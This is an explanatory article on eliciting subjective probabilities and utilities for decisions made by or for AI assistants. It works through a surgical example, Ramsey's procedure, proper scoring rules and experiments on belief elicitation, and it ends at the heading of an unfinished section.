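# Eliciting Subjective Probabilities and Utilities for AI Decisions and Value Specification

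## What separate elicitation of probabilities and utilities is

Separate elicitation is a way of working out what a person or AI system, called the principal, would want done when the outcome is uncertain. The questioner asks how likely the principal thinks the relevant events are and, separately, how good or bad each outcome would be. A fixed rule then combines the answers and picks an option. The idea belongs to decision theory, where the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it in 1926, and the same separation is used in medical decision analysis and machine learning. It matters for AI because an assistant that spends money or chooses treatments for someone has to act on that person's beliefs and desires, or on a guess at them.

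### One decision, two numbers

Take a patient who lets an AI assistant decide whether she should have an operation. If the operation succeeds she recovers fully, and if it fails she dies. Without it she goes on living with her condition. Give full recovery a utility of 1, death a utility of 0, and life with the condition a utility of u, somewhere in between. Write p for the probability that the operation succeeds. Then:

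Expected utility of operating = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Expected utility of not operating = u

Operating is better when p exceeds u. If life with the condition is worth 0.7 to her, she needs better than a 70% chance of success.

The number p is the principal's subjective probability, her degree of belief in an event on a scale from 0 to 1, and it can differ from the surgeon's. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the principal. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability. Under expected utility theory, a decision-maker should take the option with the highest expected utility. *Rational decision making in medicine* notes that in medicine this might be the treatment with the most quality-adjusted life years.

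The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Replacing every utility U with aU + b, where a is positive, doesn't change the ranking of options. Because the probabilities add up to 1, every option's expected utility changes in the same way. Suppose the assistant had put recovery at 100 and death at −50. Life with the condition would then have a utility of 55, and an operation with an 80% chance of success would have an expected utility of 70. On the original scale, these values are 0.7 and 0.8. The patient's answer determines only that life with the condition lies 70% of the way from death to recovery, which is true on both scales.

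### The action threshold

Many decisions have the form "act or don't act", and there are two ways to get them wrong. A false alarm is acting when the event does not occur. A miss is failing to act when it does. Let the false alarm cost F and the miss cost M, both measured against the right choice in the same circumstances. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and not acting has an expected cost of p × M, so acting is better when

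p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 1,000, the threshold is 100 / 1,100, or about 0.091. Someone with those costs should act on a 12% chance, because the expected cost is 88 for acting and 120 for waiting. At 5% they should wait, because the expected cost is 95 for acting and 50 for waiting.

The same formula applies to the operation. If the patient has the operation and it fails, she loses u, the utility of the life she would have kept. If she declines an operation that would have succeeded, she loses 1 − u. The threshold is therefore u / (u + (1 − u)), which equals u.

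Doctors know this as the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. It is the same expression, with B as how bad a miss is and H as how bad a false alarm is. There are four possible results (treated or not, diseased or not) and so four utilities, but the questioner doesn't need to ask for all of them. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* points out that an analysis with all four gives exactly the same answer as one with the single threshold. For a yes-or-no decision, it is enough for a patient to say, for example, that a miss would be ten times as bad as a false alarm.

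The arithmetic assumes that the probabilities and utilities are elicited separately. Suppose our patient, asked how good the operation would be, answers 0.8 because she has already allowed for a 20% chance of dying. The assistant then multiplies her answer by p = 0.8, which counts the risk twice, and gets 0.64. Because this is less than u = 0.7, it turns down an operation it should have accepted.

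Djulbegovic and colleagues find this double counting in ordinary medicine, whenever doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent. Their example is recurrent blood clots. In the classic model, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds H / (R × M), where H is now the harm of treatment, R the fraction of bad outcomes that treatment prevents, and M the risk of the bad outcome in a patient who has the disease. But when the new clot is the disease, the model counts that risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the disease (here, the predisposition to clot) as certain and calculate how large M must be for treatment to be worthwhile. This threshold is H / R, which can never be higher than the classic one.

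A hypothetical example shows the size of the mistake. If treatment causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, and the untreated risk of a clot is 20%, the classic threshold is 12.5% and the correct one is 2.5%. A doctor who compared a 10% recurrence risk with the classic threshold would withhold a treatment worth giving. The correct threshold also scales with how bad the patient considers a bleed relative to a clot, so it rises to 5% for a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad.

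### Ramsey's procedure

So far the patient has reported her probabilities and utilities directly. In "Truth and Probability", Ramsey set out to recover both from preferences alone. This is harder because a preference between two gambles depends on both beliefs and utilities, so neither can be inferred without knowing the other. *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott, 2017) reconstructs the method, which Ramsey only sketched.

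The gamble (A, E; B) gives outcome A if event E happens and outcome B if it doesn't, and U(A) is the utility of A. The experimenter first finds out how the subject ranks outcomes and such gambles.

Next comes the search for an event that the subject holds to be exactly as likely as not, and whose happening is a matter of indifference to her. Take two outcomes A and B that she does not value equally, and suppose she is indifferent between (A, E; B) and (B, E; A). If q is her probability for E, then

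q × U(A) + (1 − q) × U(B) = q × U(B) + (1 − q) × U(A)

which rearranges to (2q − 1) × (U(A) − U(B)) = 0. Since the utilities differ, q must be ½. She doesn't mind which way round the prizes go, so she must think the two sides equally likely.

With this event in hand, the experimenter can compare differences in utility. Suppose she is indifferent between (A, E; D) and (B, E; C). Every term carries the same factor of ½, so the probabilities drop out:

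U(A) + U(D) = U(B) + U(C), and therefore U(A) − U(B) = U(C) − U(D)

The step from A to B is worth as much to her as the step from C to D. Repeating this builds a scale. In the operation example, fix recovery at 1 and death at 0 and look for a state of health that she finds exactly as good as an even chance of one or the other. That state has utility ½. An even gamble between it and recovery locates ¾, and so on, until the marks close in on life with her condition. (The standard gamble, a common way of asking people for utilities, varies the chance instead of the outcome.)

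The last step runs the other way, from utilities to beliefs. Let E now be any event at all, and find an outcome C that she likes exactly as much as the gamble (A, E; B). Then

probability of E = (U(C) − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(B))

If the patient finds the operation exactly as good as a state of health whose utility has already been measured at 0.65, we can calculate her probability that it will succeed as (0.65 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.65, without asking her to name a probability.

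The first event must be one the subject doesn't care about, which Ramsey called ethically neutral, because otherwise her choices can give a false picture of her beliefs. Elliott illustrates this with pets. One outcome is owning a puppy, the other is owning a kitten, and the event is that puppies spread disease and kittens don't. Suppose she thinks the event is as likely as not. The kitten is worth 5 to her either way, while the puppy is worth 10 if puppies are healthy and 2 if they aren't, so she prefers the puppy overall, at an average of 6. "Puppy if they spread disease, kitten if not" is worth 3.5 to her, and the reverse gamble is worth 7.5. An experimenter who ignored the event's effect on the puppy's value would see her choose the gamble that gives her the preferred pet if puppies are healthy, and would wrongly conclude that she thinks disease unlikely. The general problem, state-dependent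 utility, arises whenever the worth of a payoff depends on which event occurs. The final step of the procedure avoids this problem as long as the outcomes already include the event or its absence, as "recovery after a successful operation" and "death after a failed one" do.

Philosophers have disputed whether ethically neutral events exist. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that almost nobody has any, because even the number of hairs on Dan Quayle's head matters to a person in possible worlds where they have bet on it. Elliott thinks this misses Ramsey's definition, which compares worlds that are alike in everything else, including payouts. Elliott sees a more serious problem in the definition's reliance on logical atomism, the doctrine that the world divides into basic facts that could each vary alone, which few philosophers now accept. Elliott then proves versions of Ramsey's result that don't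 need ethically neutral events. For questioning an actual patient, a coin toss in which she has no other stake is probably close enough to neutral. The objection is stronger against using the procedure to define what belief is.

A second objection, more awkward in practice, concerns the experimenter Ramsey imagined, who has persuaded the subject that he has "the power of the Almighty" and can deliver any outcome he offers. Richard Jeffrey pointed out that believing this would change many of the subject's other beliefs before anyone had measured them. To avoid this, Richard Bradley suggests asking the subject to choose as if the options were available. An assistant faces a mild form of the same problem, since a patient who hears "would you take the operation if the alternative were this?" may well wonder what the assistant knows about her odds.

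### Separate answers and holistic judgement

The obvious alternative is to ask the patient whether she wants the operation. Her answer would be a holistic judgement, meaning a direct choice between whole options, or a rating of them, that mixes beliefs and values together. Much of medicine works this way. A doctor seeing a patient with a sore throat has to judge both how probable a streptococcal infection is and whether antibiotics would do more good than harm, and according to *How do physicians decide to treat*, doctors often weigh these intuitively.

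A holistic answer is quick and may reflect things that neither number captures, but it is hard to update. Suppose two patients both decline the operation. One puts her chance of success at 0.5 and the utility of life with the condition at 0.7, while the other puts them at 0.75 and 0.9. If the hospital then publishes good evidence that the true success rate is 0.8, the first patient should have the operation and the second still shouldn't. An assistant that had recorded only the two refusals could not tell which patient should change her decision.

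The main advantage of separate elicitation is that either the probabilities or the utilities can be updated without changing the other. A better forecast replaces p without changing u. If the patient's condition worsens, u falls and the forecast stays the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends the same design for machine classifiers. The classifier should first estimate the probability of each class, then choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost, using costs that someone has specified separately.

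Separation also helps in finding out why a decision went wrong. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe a medical AI agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may assign negative utility to bothering the patient. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but the remedies are quite different. For the same reason, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, separately estimate the beliefs and action values of agents that move around simple grid worlds described in text. However, they found that changes in an agent's individual beliefs did not consistently explain shifts in which action it preferred. Correcting a probability or a utility fixes a decision only if the decision depends on it. An assistant that computes p and u and compares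 them meets this condition by construction, but a system that reports a probability and then chooses its action in some other way may not.

An assistant can use the two numbers in three ways, each more demanding than the last. It can advise the patient that a 0.8 chance is higher than her 0.7, and she can still say that 0.7 was wrong. It can decide on her behalf, perhaps while she is unconscious, with nobody there to object. It can also use the numbers to specify what a system should pursue in general, which requires utilities that cover situations no one asked about. In current training, that specification often comes from a reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs, and those comparisons are holistic judgements.

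### Whether the numbers describe anything

All of this assumes that the patient has probabilities p and utilities u. The traditional justification is a representation theorem, which proves that a person whose preferences meet a set of conditions chooses exactly as if maximising expected utility with some particular probabilities and utilities. One such condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

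How precisely the theorem fixes a utility function depends on how rich the preferences are. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which applies these ideas to language models, explains that a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes determines only the order of their utilities, so any numbers in the same order will fit. That would not help our patient, because ranking recovery above the condition and the condition above death is compatible with any u between 0 and 1. Ramsey needed preferences over gambles because they determine the spacing between utilities.

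In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that even a full set of preferences doesn't establish an agent's actual probabilities and utilities. The representation theorem shows only that the agent *can be described* as an expected-utility maximiser, just as a bank machine can be described as a tireless human teller without being one. Or suppose Sherlock Holmes satisfies all the theorem's conditions, and his beliefs and utilities are then swapped for Moriarty's while his preferences somehow stay the same. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they are now false of him.

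The numbers in the theorem have to be connected to the person's state of mind, and Meacham and Weisberg see two ways of doing this, both bad. If the connection is an empirical claim, it is contradicted by decades of experiments in which people break the theorem's conditions, and by everyday habits such as driving across town to save $10 on groceries but not to save $10 on a computer. If it is instead a stipulation that "degree of belief" means whatever the theorem assigns, it is no longer clear why anyone should care about degrees of belief so defined. The advice to maximise expected utility also becomes empty, because everyone who has such numbers already does so. Meacham and Weisberg propose treating degrees of belief and desire as notions borrowed from everyday psychology, which empirical work will have to describe more exactly.

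Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, accepts the central complaint that nothing in the best-known theorem, Leonard Savage's, guarantees that the probability it produces measures the agent's confidence. Elliott therefore stops trying to derive confidence from preference. The new theorem starts with two separate orderings, one of the agent's preferences and one of events by how confident she is in them. It links the two by assuming that she would rather stake a prize on the event she is more confident in. Given this and some further conditions, exactly one probability function fits the preferences, and it also matches the confidence ordering.

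Preferences between bets can distinguish sets of probabilities that questions about which event is more likely cannot. For example, suppose three possibilities have probabilities of either 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 or 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. Both sets rank every event, and every combination of events, in the same order. But one unit of utility staked on the most likely possibility is worth three units staked on the least likely under the first set, and four under the second. Elliott compares confidence to density, a real property whose ratios nonetheless make sense only through its relation to mass and volume.

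This answers part of the objection by explaining how exact degrees of confidence could mean something in an agent who has confidence and maximises expected utility. Elliott says that the conditions need not hold for ordinary people, so this doesn't answer the experimental evidence that Meacham and Weisberg cite. But the two-ordering setup also fairly describes separate elicitation. A questioner who asks the patient for p directly and then watches what she chooses has two sources of evidence about her confidence, and can notice when they conflict.

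Work on AI systems mostly makes only the weaker claim. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses expected utility as a stated standard and measures how closely choices conform to it, without assuming that the person or language model making them calculates expected utility internally. The measure is a single number that is zero when choices ignore expected utility and grows without limit as they approach perfect maximisation. Yamin and colleagues test whether a language model's reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. A model that passes is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some nearly rational agent who really holds those beliefs, though a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

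A description of this kind may be enough to predict what a principal will do in familiar circumstances, but acting for her requires more. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can always rescue the claim that people maximise utility by counting every impulse and habit as part of what they want. If we do this for a patient who refuses the operation out of a passing terror of anaesthetics, her u rises until the refusal looks right. The number then describes her choice perfectly, but an assistant that relied on it would keep refusing for her after the terror had gone.

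## Asking a person for probabilities

The easiest way to learn how likely a patient thinks her operation is to succeed is to ask her. Her answer may still differ from what she believes, because the question was vague or because she had a reason to give a higher or lower number. A careful questioner therefore defines the event, chooses a form of question, checks the answer against other answers, and asks again where they conflict.

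### Defining the event

"Will the operation succeed?" is ambiguous, since one patient may count surviving the week as success and another may mean a full recovery. A better question specifies a date and a record, such as "Will she be alive and free of symptoms a year from today, according to her hospital notes?" Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, were similarly specific when they asked students to bet on the 2008 US presidential election. They asked whether the winner would lead the popular vote by 5 or more percentage points, named the issue of the *New York Times* that would settle the bet, and said when they would pay if the count dragged on as it had in 2000.

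Questions about one case and questions about a frequency are also easy to confuse. The patient might think 80% of these operations probably succeed, but that the rate could be 60% or 90%. Her belief about the success rate is a distribution, even though her probability that a single operation succeeds is one number. The economist Paul Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends asking about a single randomly chosen case, partly because people's answers to the two questions don't fit together as probability theory requires. An assistant deciding about one operation needs the single-case number anyway.

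### Choosing the form of the question

A direct question ("what are the chances, out of 100?") is quick, but it gives the patient nothing to test her answer against. A bet is more concrete. The questioner might ask her the most she would pay for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If she says $80, that implies a probability of 0.8, provided she cares only about her expected winnings.

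A comparison with a chance device removes that condition. The questioner describes a wheel with a blue sector and a spinning pointer, and asks whether she would rather win a prize if the operation succeeds or win the same prize if the pointer lands on blue. The questioner then widens or narrows the blue sector until she has no preference, and the blue fraction of the wheel is her probability. Her attitude to risk doesn't affect the result because the prize is the same in both cases. State-dependent utility can still distort the comparison, since the prize is no use to her if the operation kills her.

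The chance device also provides a check. If she says 0.8, she should prefer betting on the operation to betting on blue with a wheel that is 70% blue, but should prefer the wheel if it is 90% blue. If she chooses otherwise, at least one of her answers is wrong. An even easier check is to ask her on another occasion for the chance of failure, since the two numbers should add up to 1.

### The SRI interview

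In 1975 Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), published a protocol for interviewing experts that became a standard in decision analysis. The interviewer begins by explaining what the numbers are for and looking for motives the expert may have to distort them. A sales manager, for example, may give a low forecast because they see it as a target. The interviewer and expert then define the quantity so exactly that a clairvoyant could state its value without asking what they meant, and they choose units the expert normally thinks in.

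Next the interviewer asks what the expert is relying on, to stop a recent or vivid case from dominating, and only then asks for numbers. For an uncertain quantity such as next year's sales, the interviewer starts with the extremes and asks the expert to imagine how the result could fall outside them, because starting with a best guess would tend to keep later answers close to it. The interviewer then uses the wheel to find the probability of various values, jumping between high and low ones so that the expert can't make each answer fit the last. At the end, the two plot the answers as a curve and look for kinks, and the interviewer offers bets based on the curve. An expert who strongly prefers one side of a supposedly even bet has to revise their answers.

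SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, adapts this kind of interview to groups. The experts write down their own judgements before discussion, explain their differences, and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them.

### Why the quadratic scoring rule rewards truth

Interviews take time and depend on goodwill. Experimental economists often have only an hour with a group of strangers, so they tend to pay for accuracy instead. A proper scoring rule sets the payment for a stated probability so that a person's expected payment is highest when she states her true belief. The oldest example is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. If she reports probability r for an event, she receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't.

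Let p be what she really believes. Her expected payment is

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²]

Differentiating with respect to r gives 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(p − r). The payment rises with r as long as r is below p and falls once r is above it, so the best report is p itself. Multiplying out the expression also shows the cost of a false report:

Expected payment = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

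If a reported probability is scored as 1 minus its squared error, misreporting a belief lowers the expected score by the square of the difference between the report and the belief, so small misreports lower it very little. Someone who thinks an event has probability 0.8 expects a score of 0.84 from reporting 0.8, 0.83 from reporting 0.7, and 0.80 from reporting 0.6.

A simpler-looking rule that pays r if the event happens and 1 − r if not fails altogether. The expected payment changes at a constant rate of 2p − 1 as r increases, so anyone who thinks the event more likely than not should report 1. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, explains the difference with a picture from Leonard Savage. Each report sets two payments, one for if the event happens and one for if it doesn't, and their expected value plotted against p is a straight line. A rule is proper exactly when these lines are the tangents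 of a convex curve, because the line that touches the curve at p is then the highest one available there. Any convex curve gives a proper rule, so there are many. The logarithmic rule pays the log of the probability reported for the outcome that occurs, so the penalty is unlimited if that probability was zero.

All of this supposes a person who wants the payment, which is why scoring rules do not carry over directly to language models.

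### How risk aversion spoils the rule, and two repairs

The derivation also supposes that twice the money is twice as good. Suppose instead that the patient's utility for a payment is its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. She believes 0.8, and now chooses r to maximise

0.8 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − r²)

Her expected utility is highest at about r = 0.74. A truthful report would pay her 0.96 in the likely case and 0.36 in the unlikely one. Reporting 0.74 pays about 0.93 or 0.45 instead, so she accepts slightly less in the likely case to get more in the unlikely one. Her expected payment falls from 0.840 to 0.836, but her expected utility rises from 0.904 to 0.907. If she hedged completely by reporting 0.5, she would receive 0.75 whatever happens.

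If the assistant records 0.74 as her belief, whether the error matters depends on the utility she assigns to life with the condition. If that utility is 0.7, the assistant still recommends the operation. If it is 0.77, the assistant recommends against the operation, even though she should have it given her true belief.

Paying people very little can reduce the effect of their risk attitudes on the probabilities they report, because people are closer to risk-neutral when the stakes are small. But small payments also give them little reason to think hard, so economists have looked for other solutions.

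The first is to measure the person's attitude to risk and work backwards. Andersen and colleagues had 140 students choose between gambles with known chances, in addition to betting on the election. They used the gambles to estimate how risk-averse the students were, then inferred what beliefs would have led such people to give the reports they did. The average raw report put the chance of a Democratic president at 71%. Correcting the reports raised this to 80% on the assumption that the students maximised expected utility, and to 93% under a rival theory in which people also distort the probabilities themselves. A prediction market at the time implied about 85%. Both corrections raised the estimate, but their size depended heavily on the assumed theory of choice, and researchers have not settled which theory is right.

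*A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues) corrects people's reports without choosing a theory. It puts the same paid question to each person about events with known chances and measures how far the reports differ from those chances. If the patient reports 0.74 for a draw from an urn she knows is 80% red, a report of 0.74 about something else is read as 0.8. This requires many extra questions per person and assumes that each person distorts unknown chances exactly as they distort known ones.

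The other repair is to pay in lottery tickets. The prize is fixed at, say, $8, and the score determines only the chance of winning it. Let w be her overall chance of winning. Her expected utility is then

U(0) + w × (U(8) − U(0))

Whatever the shape of U, she does best by making w as large as possible. Since w is the same expression as the expected payment above, it peaks at r = p. Hossain and Okui, who developed the method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), pay the prize when the person's prediction error is smaller than a random number. With squared error and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this produces the quadratic chances. Risk aversion no longer affects the patient's best report, but she still has to combine her own uncertainty about the event with the stated odds of the lottery.

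### What happens when people see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the lottery-ticket rule makes people truthful. This is usually hard to test because nobody knows what a participant truly believes, so they told students the probability they would be asked to report. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the students learned the chance of red, for example 8 in 10, then reported it with a slider. The prize was $8, and each student did this in ten rounds.

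Each group of about 60 students heard that truthful reporting gave them the best chance of winning the prize. The groups differed in what else they were told. Any report other than the stated chance counted as false.

| What the students learned about payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is best, plus the winning odds for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
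| The same, plus a calculator for the overall odds | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Truth is best, plus a verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Truth is best, and nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Knowing the incentives made people less truthful and shifted their answers towards 50%. When the true chance was not 50%, 28.3% of reports from the fully informed students had moved in that direction, compared with 5.8% from students who knew only that telling the truth was best. Another group started with the same limited information but saw their odds of winning after every round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

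The rule's arithmetic may explain why. With a true chance of 80%, reporting 70% cuts the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Gaining 15 points and losing 5 looks attractive to anyone who doesn't weight the two by their probabilities, but it lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. Danz and colleagues then offered 162 people the underlying pairs of lottery tickets without mentioning beliefs. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance. The calculator helped in the main experiment, which suggests that people had trouble combining the odds, but it left many false reports unexplained. Measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

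The bias can hide a real difference. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of competition between men and women, women who had not seen the odds rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 points lower than men with similar performance rated theirs. Among people who had seen the odds, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The quadratic rule in money failed the same test, with 39.2% false reports when participants saw the incentives and 25.6% when they didn't. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre.

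Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found much less misreporting. They had people answer alone and in pairs, and read the pairs' chat messages for signs of manipulation. When asked the chance of drawing red from a jar with 12 red balls out of 20, 96.6% of individuals answered correctly under the lottery-ticket rule if they were shown the incentives, and 92.1% did if they weren't. The chats showed a lot of confusion on hard questions but little manipulation. Healy and Kagel suspect the slider caused the difference in results, since their own participants typed a number, and it may well explain some of it. But the correct answers to their two simplest probability questions were 60% and 50%, and Danz and colleagues had also found that showing the incentives made almost no difference at exactly 50%. Those two questions are therefore weak evidence of how accurately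 someone who believes 20% or 80% would report it.

Before relying on a payment scheme, researchers can test for all these kinds of errors with the check Danz and colleagues used. They ask the person about a few events whose chances the person already knows, with and without showing the incentives, and see whether the answers change.

### Price lists and plain questions

With a price list, a questioner can pay a person for comparing an event with a chance device. Each of 100 rows offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% to 100%. The patient says where she would switch from the event to the stated chance, and the questioner draws one row at random and pays her according to her choice in it. If she believes the event is 80% likely but switches at 70%, then on the rows in between she gets a lottery that she thinks is worse than the bet on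 the event. She never has to combine two kinds of uncertainty, so truthful reporting is best for her under weaker assumptions than the lottery-ticket rule requires. But the incentives are half as strong, since reporting r when she believes p lowers her chance of winning by only (r − p)² / 2.

Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, argues for using a menu of choices (a price list) instead of more "band-aid fixes" to the quadratic rule. Healy and Kagel also recommend the price list, and they recommend putting the details in the instructions rather than on the screen where people answer.

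It is less clear that payment is worth the trouble. When Healy and Kagel paid people by the defective linear rule, under which the best answer to the jar question was 100%, 89.8% of individuals still gave the honest 60%. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared plain, unpaid questions with two paid methods, the lottery-ticket rule and a random-number relative of the price list. The lottery-ticket rule led to larger errors than plain questions, and the random-number method also did somewhat worse. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from CRC TRR 190, the research centre that published the study, skill with numbers reduced errors under the random-number method but not under the lottery-ticket rule. An earlier comparison,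 *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found no difference in average accuracy between paying for accuracy and paying a flat fee when participants had been told the chances.

However, Danz and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which paid answers beat unpaid ones, and Healy and Kagel associate unpaid questions with noisier answers and more automatic replies of 50%. The recent online results also come largely from people with no reason to mislead anyone, unlike a surgeon whose reputation depends on the forecast or a patient who wants to sound brave. For a cooperative principal, a plain question followed by a couple of comparisons with the wheel is probably enough.

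For some decisions, the assistant doesn't need even that much. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a belief exceeds the cutoff that matters, which allows simpler and stronger incentives. If the patient's action threshold is 0.7, the assistant could ask whether she thinks her chances are better than 70%. But if her utilities later change, the threshold will move, and her old answer may be useless.

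### Overconfidence

People can report their beliefs truthfully and still forecast badly. Their probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so that about 80% of the things they call 80% likely come true. In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained various unknown quantities. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so about 40% of the time. After the students got feedback on their errors, it still fell outside 23% of the time. Weather forecasters, who get feedback every day, are far better calibrated when they give chances of rain.

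*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) divides overconfidence into three mistakes: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure of one's answers. As tasks get harder, people tend to overestimate their scores more but overrate themselves relative to others less. Alpert and Raiffa's students were too sure of their answers, which is the mistake that most distorts stated probabilities.

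Checking a person's calibration requires comparing their probabilities with the outcomes of many settled questions, more than one might expect. Of 20 events that a well-calibrated person calls 80% likely, about 16 should happen, but 13 would not be very surprising. If only 130 out of 200 happened, chance would no longer plausibly explain the shortfall. A patient facing one operation has no such record of predictions about operations, though her surgeon may have one.

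Overconfidence is an error in the person's belief, not in how it was elicited, so more careful questioning may only record the same overconfident number accurately. An assistant that lowers an overconfident patient's 0.95 to 0.8 has replaced her belief with a better forecast, and it should tell her so.

### How the possibilities are divided up

The probabilities people state also depend on which possibilities are listed. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. With the full diagram, people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A shorter diagram left out several major causes. Adding their share to "all other problems" should have raised it to about 47%, but people gave it 14%.

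Craig Fox and Robert Clemen later proposed that people start by spreading probability evenly over whatever categories they see, and then adjust too little. Suppose the patient believes the operation has a 0.8 probability of success, but her answer gives a weight of one quarter to the even split and three quarters to her belief. If the form lists success and failure, she gives success a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.725. If it lists success and three kinds of failure, she gives success 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6625. With a threshold of 0.7, she would have the operation after filling in the first form but not the second.

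You can expose the effect by asking again with the categories split or merged and checking whether the totals change. This works best without payment, because payment gives people a reason to hedge, and in a yes-or-no question hedging and even spreading both pull the answer towards 50%.

### Splitting a probability into conditional parts

Decision analysts often break a hard question into easier ones. Suppose the operation's success depends on whether the damage to the patient's heart is limited. She thinks there is a 0.75 chance that it is, and puts success at 0.9 if so and 0.5 if not. Her overall probability should be

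0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

Whether this beats asking her outright depends on the errors in her answers. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer analysed the problem in 1988, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Let b be the chance of limited damage, and let a and c be the chances of success with and without it. A small error in a shifts the result by b times as much, an error in c by 1 − b times, and an error in b by a − c times. If the three errors are independent and typically as large as the error in a direct answer, splitting the question reduces the random error when

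b² + (1 − b)² + (a − c)² < 1

Here the left side is 0.785, so the typical error shrinks by about 11%. With b = 0.9, a = 0.95 and c = 0.3, the left side is 1.24, so the direct question is better. Splitting works best when the condition is quite uncertain and doesn't change the answer too much.

Errors in the same direction compound instead of cancelling out. If success requires five steps, each with a 0.9 chance given the ones before, the overall chance is 0.59. Someone who underestimates each chance as 0.85 gets 0.44. Experiments on quantities, where people multiply several estimates together, have also given mixed results. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that splitting a quantity into parts improved estimates of extreme and very uncertain quantities but often made other estimates worse.

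The questioner can check a patient's answers by asking for the overall probability directly as well as for its component probabilities. If she says 0.9 directly and her component probabilities imply 0.8, the questioner can show her both numbers and ask which of her answers she would change. The direct question needs to come before she sees the 0.8, because otherwise she may simply repeat it.

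## Asking a person for utilities

No later event can show whether life with her condition was really worth 0.7 to a patient. The questioner can only compare her answers with one another, so the choice of questions matters even more than it does for probabilities, which outcomes can eventually test.

The quickest method is to ask the patient to rate her current life on a scale where death is 0 and full recovery is 100. In 1996 Wakker and Deneffe warned in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that such a rating has no established link to the utility used in expected utility calculations. A patient might rate her life at 70 and still refuse any operation with less than a 90% chance of success. The correct number for the calculation is 90, because utilities have to reflect the risks she would accept for a better outcome, so the standard methods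 use questions about gambles.

### The standard gamble and the certainty equivalent

In a standard gamble, the questioner offers the patient a choice between life with her condition for certain and a treatment that brings full recovery with probability p and death otherwise. She would probably take the treatment at p = 0.99 and refuse it at p = 0.3. The questioner varies p until she has no preference. With recovery at 1 and death at 0, her answer solves

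u(condition) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so the probability she names is the utility. In our example the imaginary treatment is almost identical to the real operation, which means that the question asks her directly for her action threshold.

The certainty equivalent keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure outcome instead. This requires an outcome that comes in amounts, such as years of healthy life. Suppose the gamble gives her 40 healthy years or immediate death, with equal chances, and she finds it exactly as good as 12 healthy years for certain. If 40 years has a utility of 1 and immediate death 0, then

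u(12 years) = 0.5 × u(40 years) + 0.5 × u(0 years) = 0.5

The questioner fills in the rest of the scale with more 50-50 gambles, such as one between 12 and 40 years, as in Ramsey's procedure. To place her condition on this scale, the questioner asks her how many healthy years would be as good as her remaining years with the condition.

### The trade-off method

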